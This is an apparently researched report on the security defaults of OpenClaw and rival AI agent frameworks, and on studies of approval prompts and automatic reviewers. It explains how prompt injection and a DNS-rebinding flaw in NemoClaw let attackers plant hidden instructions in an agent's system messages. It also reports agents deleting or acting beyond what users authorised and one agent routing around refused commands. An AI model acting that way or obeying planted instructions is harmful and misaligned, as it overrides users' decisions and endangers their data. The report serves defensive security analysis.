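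The reviewer uses the same model as the agent unless the owner chooses another, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. OpenClaw instructs the reviewer to treat everything in the command as untrusted. If a command contains text meant to influence the decision, OpenClaw is supposed to refer it to the owner. The maintainers suggest running the agent on a cheap local model and the review on a stronger one, which is sensible because only commands outside the allowlist need review. Their announcement has no figures for how often the reviewer approves harmful commands.

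They cite Guardian, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, as their model. Codex runs ordinary work in a sandbox, so Guardian mainly reviews requests to go beyond it. When OpenClaw's reviewer approves a command on the host, the command runs with all of the owner's file permissions, so a mistaken approval can do more damage than in Codex. The exception is sessions that OpenClaw runs through Codex, which use Codex's sandbox where it is available.

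### The fallback and the documentation in June

OpenClaw now blocks the command if the owner has not set a fallback, according to the June edition of its *Exec approvals* documentation, shipped with version 2026.6.9. The May edition gave `deny` as the default in one place but listed `full` among the default host settings in another. If `full` was the real value, an owner who had turned on prompts but had not changed the fallback could have had commands run when nobody was able to refuse them.

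The change is a clear improvement for owners who use approval prompts or automatic review, but it makes no difference on a fresh install, which does not prompt for approval.

The June edition also recommends using `tools.exec.mode`, the setting that owners had used to turn on automatic review in May, instead of setting `security` and `ask` separately. The setting's five values are `deny`, `allowlist`, `ask`, `auto` and `full`. OpenClaw explains that `ask` and `auto` use the same underlying settings and differ only in whether a person or the automatic reviewer first considers a command that isn't on the allowlist.

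The documentation became less clear about the default, however. The June edition no longer has the sentence that calls unprompted mode the default, but it still has the strict sample file. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* also recommends `auto` for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default". A newcomer who read both pages could easily conclude that a fresh install reviews or blocks commands.

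### Version 2.0 and the releases since

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 as version 2026.8.1. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts more than 16,000 code contributions in it, about half of all those ever merged into the project. The release broke from a hectic schedule of 106 previous releases in 230 days, more than most owners could have checked for changed defaults.

The developers mainly wanted to make OpenClaw easier to start using. They cut some configuration and moved much of the rest out of the initial setup, so people now finish setting it up by talking to it. This will suit most newcomers, but they may already be using the agent before they think about what it should be allowed to do.

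TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default but improves other protections. It masks requests for credentials, which keeps passwords out of the chat history and away from the model. It shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and a one-time approval expires if an automation's behaviour changes. Masking does not protect passwords stored on disk, because on a default install a shell command can read any credential file that the owner's account can read.

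Version 2.0 also lets several people work with the same agent, with access ranging from read-only to full participation. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that a read-only session has no file-editing tools and denies shell commands, at least for the tools OpenClaw manages itself. Full access requires administrator rights. The agent's code enforces these limits, so a misled model can't override them.

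In September, OpenClaw loosened a default for shared installations. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, agents with the relevant tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, if the settings for conversation access are missing. The maintainers disclosed this in an upgrade note near the top and advised people who do not trust each other to use separate gateways. They were much franker about this change than they had been about the command default in April.

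The rule that the stricter setting wins now also has an exception. In July, according to OpenClaw, an approvals file still took precedence if it was stricter than the main configuration. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, full-access sessions on the gateway can skip the host's approval check. Owners who keep a strict approvals file as a backstop may want to confirm that it still applies.

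The latest direct observation of the command default is from version 2026.9.3. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a machine-written summary of a hands-on test by Parvez Mohammed, reports that the interface showed "Default (Full Access)" after a new installation and that the gateway accepted only local connections. Such a summary is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with the documentation from the spring.

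Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) dates version 2026.11.3 to 10 November and describes its focus as task handoffs, clearer tool errors, authentication and workspace connections. That version probably still gives commands full access by default. An owner can check with `openclaw exec-policy show`, which prints the policy in force on the local machine.

| Version or month in 2026 | Change | Commands on a fresh install without a sandbox |
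|---|---|---|
| Before 2026.3.31 | Commands went to a sandbox that was off | Probably ran without a prompt |
| 2026.3.31 | A missing sandbox could now cause an error | May have failed or needed approval |
| 2026.4.2 | Host default set to `full` and `off` | Run without a prompt |
| May | Automatic review added as an option | No change |
| 2026.6.9 | A missing fallback means `deny` | No change |
| 2026.8.1 (2.0) | Simpler setup, sandbox still off | No reported change |
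| 2026.9.3 | Interface shows "Default (Full Access)" | Run without a prompt |

### The Trail of Bits audit

The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 confirmed vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, none of them critical. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account from September, reports that the maintainers fixed all actionable issues in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support release 2026.7.33.

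Several of the flaws had similar causes. In some cases, a permission did not carry over correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps. In others, OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, or it checked one resource and then acted on another. The researchers also found that an agent on a long task could keep using access after the owner had revoked it. In the spring, Suwansathit and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which separate pieces of code each used its own method to identify a sender.

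The absence of critical findings is encouraging, given that seven of the gateway advisories filed by mid-April were rated critical. But the two counts are only loosely comparable, because the findings came from a single engagement by one team, while the advisories came from everyone who sent in a report.

The audit does not show whether the default setting for commands is safe, because running commands on the host without an approval prompt is intended behaviour and does not count as a vulnerability.

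Trail of Bits did the work under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. Researchers use AI models to search open-source projects for flaws, and OpenAI says security engineers review the findings before they reach maintainers. This review matters because maintainers already receive many plausible reports that turn out to be wrong. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week.

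### Who sets the default

OpenAI also has close ties to OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger joined the company in February, and OpenClaw was to become a foundation with OpenAI's continued support, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. In early March, SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) described the foundation as still to come. By the end of August, the project's blog listed Rudolph as community manager of the OpenClaw Foundation.

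OpenAI employs the project's creator, supports its foundation and backs the programme that audited it. These ties make the audit less independent than one by an unconnected firm, but they are no reason to doubt the 24 findings, which the maintainers had to fix in public code.

OpenAI's own precautions differ from OpenClaw's defaults. In November, OpenAI described how it runs similar persistent agents internally, with protections that include Codex's sandbox and automatic review. Both are optional in OpenClaw. A company has more to lose than a hobbyist and more staff to configure these protections, but the comparison suggests that agents can do useful work with both turned on.

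### Operator choice and its critics

The maintainers argue that OpenClaw "should protect people without taking away operator choice". Some owners run it on a spare machine or in their own sandbox, where a prompt adds little. Prompts also interrupt the help people want from a personal agent. In Rudolph's example, the owner's brother texts to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him, and it does. Approving every step could easily take the owner longer than searching for the receipt.

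Critics reply that most owners are not equipped to make this choice. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) in February, credited the project with trying to keep users alert but thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems. He also saw no easy fix, because the agent's freedom to act is what makes it attractive, and said wider access makes such systems both more enjoyable to use and more dangerous. The concern extends to workplaces. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats the agent as a new kind of privileged access, which companies normally grant to few people and watch closely.

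Giving owners a choice is a good reason to keep unprompted mode available, but a weak reason to make it the default. Owners would have the same options if OpenClaw started in `auto`, and a single command, `openclaw exec-policy preset yolo`, already switches a local installation to full access. A better argument for the current default is that an agent working overnight will stall if it needs an answer from someone who is asleep, and automatic review adds a model call for each unlisted command.

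Despite those drawbacks, the maintainers call `auto` the better fit for enterprises, which usually have someone able to change a configuration file. Home users are less likely to have that help, and they get full access by default. In January, Steinberger warned that most non-technical people should not install OpenClaw. Version 2.0 made installation much easier for them but left them with the permissive default.

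## OpenClaw's derivatives and rivals

By default, most projects that followed OpenClaw restrict an agent's commands more than OpenClaw does. NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw run the agent in a container, IronClaw runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, and Hermes Agent runs commands on the host but checks for dangerous ones first. Nanobot has a sandbox, but users have to turn it on.

OpenClaw's derivatives and rivals had different aims. IronClaw, begun in February 2026, reimplements OpenClaw's idea in Rust and gives up some features for security. NemoClaw, released in March, runs OpenClaw itself inside a protected environment. Nanobot's developers wanted a program small enough to review, and its core loop is under 6,000 lines of Python. NanoClaw is designed for both isolation and small size. By the project's own count, it has about 29,300 lines of code, compared with 434,453 for OpenClaw. Hermes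 Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is closer to OpenClaw in scope, with chat apps, scheduled jobs and long-term memory.

| Project | Main aim | Where actions run by default | As of (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | Isolation and small size | Container | March |
| IronClaw | Security | WebAssembly, for tools called directly | May |
| NemoClaw | A safer way to run OpenClaw | Container | May |
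| Nanobot | Small size | Host, with an optional sandbox on Linux | May |
| Hermes Agent | Broad features | Host | April, unchanged in current documentation |

### What a command can reach

According to NanoClaw's documentation, its agents run in a container as an unprivileged user and can access only the folders the owner has shared with that container. A command to delete a folder of invoices in Downloads would have no effect unless the owner had shared that folder.

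The documentation calls these containers "lightweight Linux VMs", which overstates the isolation provided by Docker, the default. On Linux, Docker containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. In March 2026 NanoClaw announced a stronger option that uses Docker Sandboxes to run all the containers inside a small virtual machine. TechTarget described Docker Sandboxes as experimental at the time. In the setup described in a Docker guide, Claude Code runs inside the sandbox without permission prompts, but the owner's real API key stays outside. A proxy adds the key to outgoing requests, so a malicious command cannot steal the key but could presumably still run up the owner's API bill.

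Nvidia's NemoClaw builds OpenClaw's configuration into a container image, so the agent cannot loosen its own settings. It also filters outgoing connections. Nvidia did not modify OpenClaw's code, so NemoClaw presumably lacks approval prompts too, but a bad command can reach much less than it could in OpenClaw.

IronClaw limits directly called tools to a workspace folder and a list of permitted web addresses, but tools connected through MCP fall outside that sandbox. Nanobot's developers left their sandbox off because it works only on Linux and they wanted the same behaviour on Windows and macOS. That is a weak reason to leave Linux users unprotected, since the installer could turn the sandbox on wherever it works.

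### Hermes Agent's approvals

In April, Hermes Agent asked users to approve dangerous commands. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) called this approval system "a core security boundary". The policy also listed an `auto` mode that approved commands after a delay, even if the user was away.

A later edition of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* reverses the claim, stating that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system" and specifically excluding the approval system. The revision is right, but by default commands still run on the host without isolation.

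Hermes Agent's approval default has changed. An earlier edition of its documentation, hosted by Mintlify, gives the default as `manual`, in which the user decides on every flagged command. The current security page gives it as `smart`, in which a second model approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain cases to the user. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the command does not run. Scheduled jobs cannot run flagged commands unless the user has permanently approved that kind of command.

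OpenClaw's optional `auto` mode reviews every command that is not on the owner's allowlist. Hermes Agent reviews only commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder or piping a download into the shell, and runs everything else immediately. It would review the command that deletes the invoices, but a plain `curl` command that uploads a password file matches nothing on the published list and would probably run. A mail program moving messages to the trash would probably run too, so this default might not have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

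Another gap is that when a user types a request at the computer, Hermes Agent can write and run a Python script that deletes files without first asking the user for approval. If the same request comes through a chat app, Hermes Agent asks once for approval of the whole script. The more lenient rule is based on the assumption that a person at the keyboard is supervising, but Hermes Agent does not show that person the script for approval.

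Hermes Agent keeps one protection even in unprompted mode. It blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, including `rm -rf /`, and has no option to override this. Open Interpreter's developers had relied on the model to refuse that command. Enforcing the refusal in code is more reliable, although few real accidents involve such obviously destructive commands.

Users who switch to a Docker container lose the pattern checks, because Nous Research considers the container sufficient protection. That is reasonable for files on the host, but less so for `git push --force`, which can overwrite a project's history on a remote server. The documentation uses this command as an example of one an owner might want to block permanently. Such rules also apply inside containers, but the list is empty until the owner adds to it.

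Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes the product as "secure-by-default", but its cautious starting configuration changes both the approval mode and where commands run. Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* gives the product's defences three points out of 15, two more than the firm gave Open Interpreter. The assessment describes seven layers of defence and the current documentation has eight, so it probably covers an earlier version, but its main complaint about host execution still applies.

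Hermes Agent is stricter about who can give it orders. By default, it denies unknown senders and, in most chat apps, sends them a pairing code, as OpenClaw does, but it does not reply to email from strangers. People who install NanoClaw add each chat app themselves, so a new installation has fewer channels through which outsiders can reach it. Before installing a skill, a type of extension, Hermes Agent scans it for suspicious access to environment variables, where programs often store passwords.

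### How much depends on the framework

An attack can fail because the framework blocks it or because the model refuses. Three evaluations from spring 2026 separate these two causes to different degrees.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 205 cases in 13 attack categories, from scouting a network to disrupting a business. The agents were OpenClaw and five versions that Chinese companies had built mainly for convenience: Zhipu's AutoClaw, Tencent's QClaw, Moonshot's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw. On average, more than 65 percent of the reconnaissance attacks succeeded, probably because listing accounts or probing a network looks like ordinary administration.

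Most of the products used different models, so their scores reflect differences in both product and model. QClaw, for example, ran Claude Sonnet 4 and failed 86 percent of the tests on stealing credentials, but the paper's figures don't show how OpenClaw would have done with that model. OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared more directly because both ran Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 67 percent in KimiClaw. Those percentages are consistent with one and eight successes in twelve cases, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

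The cause of the difference between KimiClaw and OpenClaw is less certain. KimiClaw passes requests to an OpenClaw gateway, so the two share much of their code. KimiClaw's extra tools, hosting or settings could explain the difference. Comparing models on OpenClaw gives even weaker evidence. Data theft succeeded in 20 percent of cases with Kimi K2.5 and in none with GPT-5.4 Mini, but that gap might be a single case out of five.

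In May, Pirch and colleagues better isolated the framework's effect by running the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5, in four agents, mostly on default settings. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot, sandbox on | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
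| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Sending messages or fetching any web page | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs or evading audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven tests, but four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. Nanobot therefore had the lower failure rate, even though it was built to be small. If all five attacks on protected files and secrets succeeded on a fresh install, without the sandbox, Nanobot would fail 12 of the 15 tests.

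Sandboxes worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop, but did nothing to keep one user's conversations from another. In all four agents, someone allowed to message the agent could extract another person's data and make the agent contact strangers. NemoClaw failed every test of separation between users, skills and memory because its container encloses the whole agent without separating anything inside it. The lack of separation matters little to someone who uses an agent alone, but a family or office sharing one would need a separate agent for each person.

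The researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most attacks still worked, though some needed rewording, and one did not succeed on GPT-5.5 within the token budget. These results support their view that the weaknesses lay in the framework, at least for attacks chosen to test its architecture.

The June evaluation, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger role for the model. The researchers ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a slimmed-down OpenClaw derivative with added defences, and tested each framework with five models. They planted fake credentials in the workspace before a run, then checked for leaks in nine output channels, such as replies, outgoing messages and logs.

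With GPT-5.4, SeClaw cut the attack success rate from 70 to 22 percent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22 percent on every framework, so SeClaw made almost no difference. On this benchmark, an OpenClaw owner using GPT-5.4 could have reduced successful attacks about as much by switching to Claude Opus 4.6 as by switching to SeClaw. SeClaw helped Gemini 3 Flash only slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable in SeClaw to prompt injection and to attacks on stored memory and settings.

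Malicious plugins succeeded every time in the unhardened configurations, whichever model was used, because a plugin runs inside the gateway process and can act without the model. SeClaw reduced this risk partly by removing the loader for plugins bundled with skills. This is a good defence, but users lose those plugins, and the 48-point drop reflects the removal as well as SeClaw's active protections.

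This design best separates the effects of framework and model because it tested each framework with each model. It also used the actual agent software and simulated only outside services such as Google Workspace. But SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many ways, so the result cannot show which default an OpenClaw owner should change first.

### The model server that NemoClaw exposed

A wrapper adds code and network connections, which can have flaws that the original program did not. On 25 August 2026, researchers at Oasis Security disclosed such a flaw in NemoClaw, which let a malicious web page change the model behind the agent. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains how the flaw worked.

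NemoClaw can run its model locally through Ollama, a program that serves language models on the user's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer. A container cannot connect to it under that setting, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections on all of the computer's network interfaces. Because Ollama has no login, other devices on the same network could then use the server. The installer still displayed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434". BabyAGI's dashboard sample similarly gave a local address for a page that was open to the network.

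A malicious website could also reach Ollama. After the user opened the attacker's page, the attacker could point the site's domain name to the user's own computer. The browser would still treat the address as the same site and let the page's script talk to Ollama. Ollama normally blocks this by rejecting requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name, but it skips that check when it listens beyond the local machine, as NemoClaw had set it to do.

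The researchers used this access to edit the model's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Their version added a hidden instruction to every system message, including OpenClaw's, so starting a new conversation did not remove it.

NemoClaw's sandbox still protected the host's files from the agent, but an attacker could influence what the agent did with any account or code repository it was allowed to use. The flaw affected only people who ran a local model through Ollama. Ollama's default would have kept the server off the network, so NemoClaw's configuration was less safe in this respect.

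Nvidia published a fix the same day and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that Nvidia's bulletin lists version 0.0.25 as both the last affected version and the fixed one, so owners have to check for a particular code change. The bulletin also lists the possible effects as information disclosure and denial of service, although the researchers had shown that an attacker could alter the model, which seems worse than either.

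In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that, in the setups it covers, NemoClaw's current design refuses to use an Ollama server that is open to the network. Refusing is better than warning, since owners had no reason to check after seeing the installer's reassuring message. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks as of the disclosure.

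This was one of several flaws Nvidia disclosed that day. Two, both with severity scores of 9.9, were in OpenShell, the sandbox that NemoClaw depends on. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes one as a sandbox escape in versions up to 0.0.33, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) places the other in the interface that creates sandboxes. An attacker needed some existing access to exploit either. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026), NemoClaw's link to Telegram had a command injection flaw. The same site's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) reports that NemoClaw's installation process could run untrusted code.

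An earlier flaw undermined the wrapper's main purpose more directly. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), NemoClaw did not properly keep the host's environment variables out of the sandbox before version 0.0.18, so prompt injection could lead the agent to read them and send them out. Plain OpenClaw is still not the safer choice, since its commands run on the host without a sandbox. But owners who chose NemoClaw for its protection have to keep the wrapper and its sandbox up to date as well as the agent.

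Hermes Agent has needed urgent repairs too. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) reports that version 0.13.0, released on 7 May, fixed eight highest-priority security problems. The release turned on secret masking by default and tied permissions based on Discord roles to a particular server. The release notes mention the security fixes in their opening paragraph, where owners are likely to see them. But the release contained 864 code changes since the previous version, so anyone reviewing it before installing had a lot to read. The pace has continued, and Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) lists a test build of version 0.23.4 on 25 November.

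### Did users move?

In May 2026, OpenClaw had 366,200 stars on GitHub, according to Pirch and colleagues. Nanobot had 41,300, NemoClaw 19,900 and IronClaw 12,100, together about a fifth of OpenClaw's total. An undated figure on NanoClaw's website puts that project at 31,100.

GitHub stars are bookmarks and don't measure use. One person can star all five projects without installing any, and few people remove a star when they stop using a program. People who use a packaged version such as Tencent's QClaw, which lets them control a computer from WeChat, may never visit GitHub. NemoClaw's users still run OpenClaw, so they haven't left it. The star counts therefore can't show how many owners switched, but they do suggest that developers' interest stayed mostly with OpenClaw and that, among the three rivals in the May count, small size attracted more interest than security did.

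Users who switch from OpenClaw to Nanobot may not lose much ability. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) tested both programs on the same 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31 percent and Nanobot 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a more detailed test on 23 tasks, OpenClaw typically took three times as long as Nanobot and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. The comparison is rough because the records for the main test do not include complete version details or model settings.

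## Whether people read confirmation prompts, and automatic review

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they notice a bad request and refuse it. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter both relied on confirmation prompts in 2023, although AutoGPT also let users approve commands in advance. In the largest test so far, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, and they missed more bad requests as the session went on.

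Some developers now let a second model decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic made this automatic review the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Claude Code is a commercial product, included here because comparable figures for open-source agents are scarce.

### What a 97 percent approval rate measures

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Neither figure measures how closely users read the requests or how many requests were dangerous.

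A high approval rate is weak evidence that users don't read confirmation prompts. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved 99.1 percent of real requests from OpenAI's own use of Codex, but refused 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task.

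Anthropic's better argument is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer who wants a different design will choose Claude Code's "No, keep planning" option even when the plan is safe.

The 97 percent approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point used unprompted mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in unprompted mode. About half of command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands from prompts. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python`, which permits almost any action. OpenAI found the same habit among its staff. One configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy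 of itself in YOLO mode. These choices are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because they stop future prompts.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

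Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so adding these testers as a second check would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and people paid to finish a task have a reason to approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic reviewer would have blocked in those sessions. Even so, developers working on their own code would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the reviewer.

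*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same decline as a hypothesis for future work, with people reviewing requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It also suggests that developers who watch the agent's output, ready to interrupt, pay less attention to the prompts. Watching the output may work for edits they can undo, but a deletion can finish before they react.

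Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and filesystems, found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, does not show what the script contains. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in the products they compared show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after view, appear mostly for file edits, so users get the least help with shell commands, which can do the most damage.

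### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

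About three-quarters of participants said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and if people do it, a high approval rate is less worrying. But most testers in Anthropic's test approved the dangerous command, which should have attracted that kind of attention. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with unusually strong views on permissions.

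A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee said that after so many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. An "always allow" button does something similar when it makes one hurried approval permanent.

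Refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A user who refuses a command may mean to rule out its goal, but the agent can still pursue that goal with a different command.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

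In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

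The first group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Method | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
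| Model review, then ask | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules did significantly worse than per-action approval. They also did worse than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three methods.

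When a model reviewed actions first, participants in this study still approved 46 percent of the unrequested ones, although a common argument for automatic review is that people will read the few remaining prompts more carefully. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants and only three that the task required, so most of the prompts deserved a refusal. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also the three necessary ones.

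The participants may not have minded the actions. Some were mild, and 84 percent of this group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody's real money or data was at stake.

Even so, people refused far more often in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a coding agent's prompts are usually closer to those in Anthropic's test.

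### Between constant prompts and opaque review

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposals had three main aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieved all three.

The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or a model reviewer that users could not inspect or adjust much. When the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, a model sometimes approved actions without telling them. In their example, the action was creating an email draft, which is harmless, but anyone who picked that setting would expect to be asked. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, which was off by default and applied to either every tool in a session or none.

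Fixed rules avoid both problems. For example, a rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines needs no confirmation prompt or second model. But someone has to write the rule, and most of Yan's participants would not commit to even a simple "never" rule.

### How automatic review works

In automatic review, the framework sends a risky action to a second model before running it, and that model allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Products differ in which actions they review and what information they give the second model.

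Claude Code skips the review for tools that only read, and for edits inside the project folder, which users can check through version control. It reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions. A fast first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second check examines the action in more detail and makes the decision.

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text of any page or file the agent has read. Injected text therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. If a user writes "clean up old branches" and the agent proposes deleting branches from a shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

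OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that also sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. This gives the reviewer more context, such as where the agent found the name of a file it is trying to delete, but also exposes it to any injected text in those outputs. OpenClaw's optional reviewer gets the command and some technical details but not the conversation, so it would not have seen Summer Yue's instruction to her agent to wait.

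After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround, which addresses the interviewee's complaint if the model follows it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

In early tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The fast check alone missed 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic therefore accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

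In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Claude Code's new default

Anthropic added automatic review to Claude Code as an optional preview for teams on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. People who had chosen another default kept it.

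Besides the study of testers, Anthropic gave three kinds of safety data. One came from real sessions in May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded these sessions for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users had picked their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging could also have favoured one mode, for instance if blocked attempts caused harmless sessions to be flagged.

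Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had seen some of them, but the improvement carried over to a separate set it never saw, where the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed.

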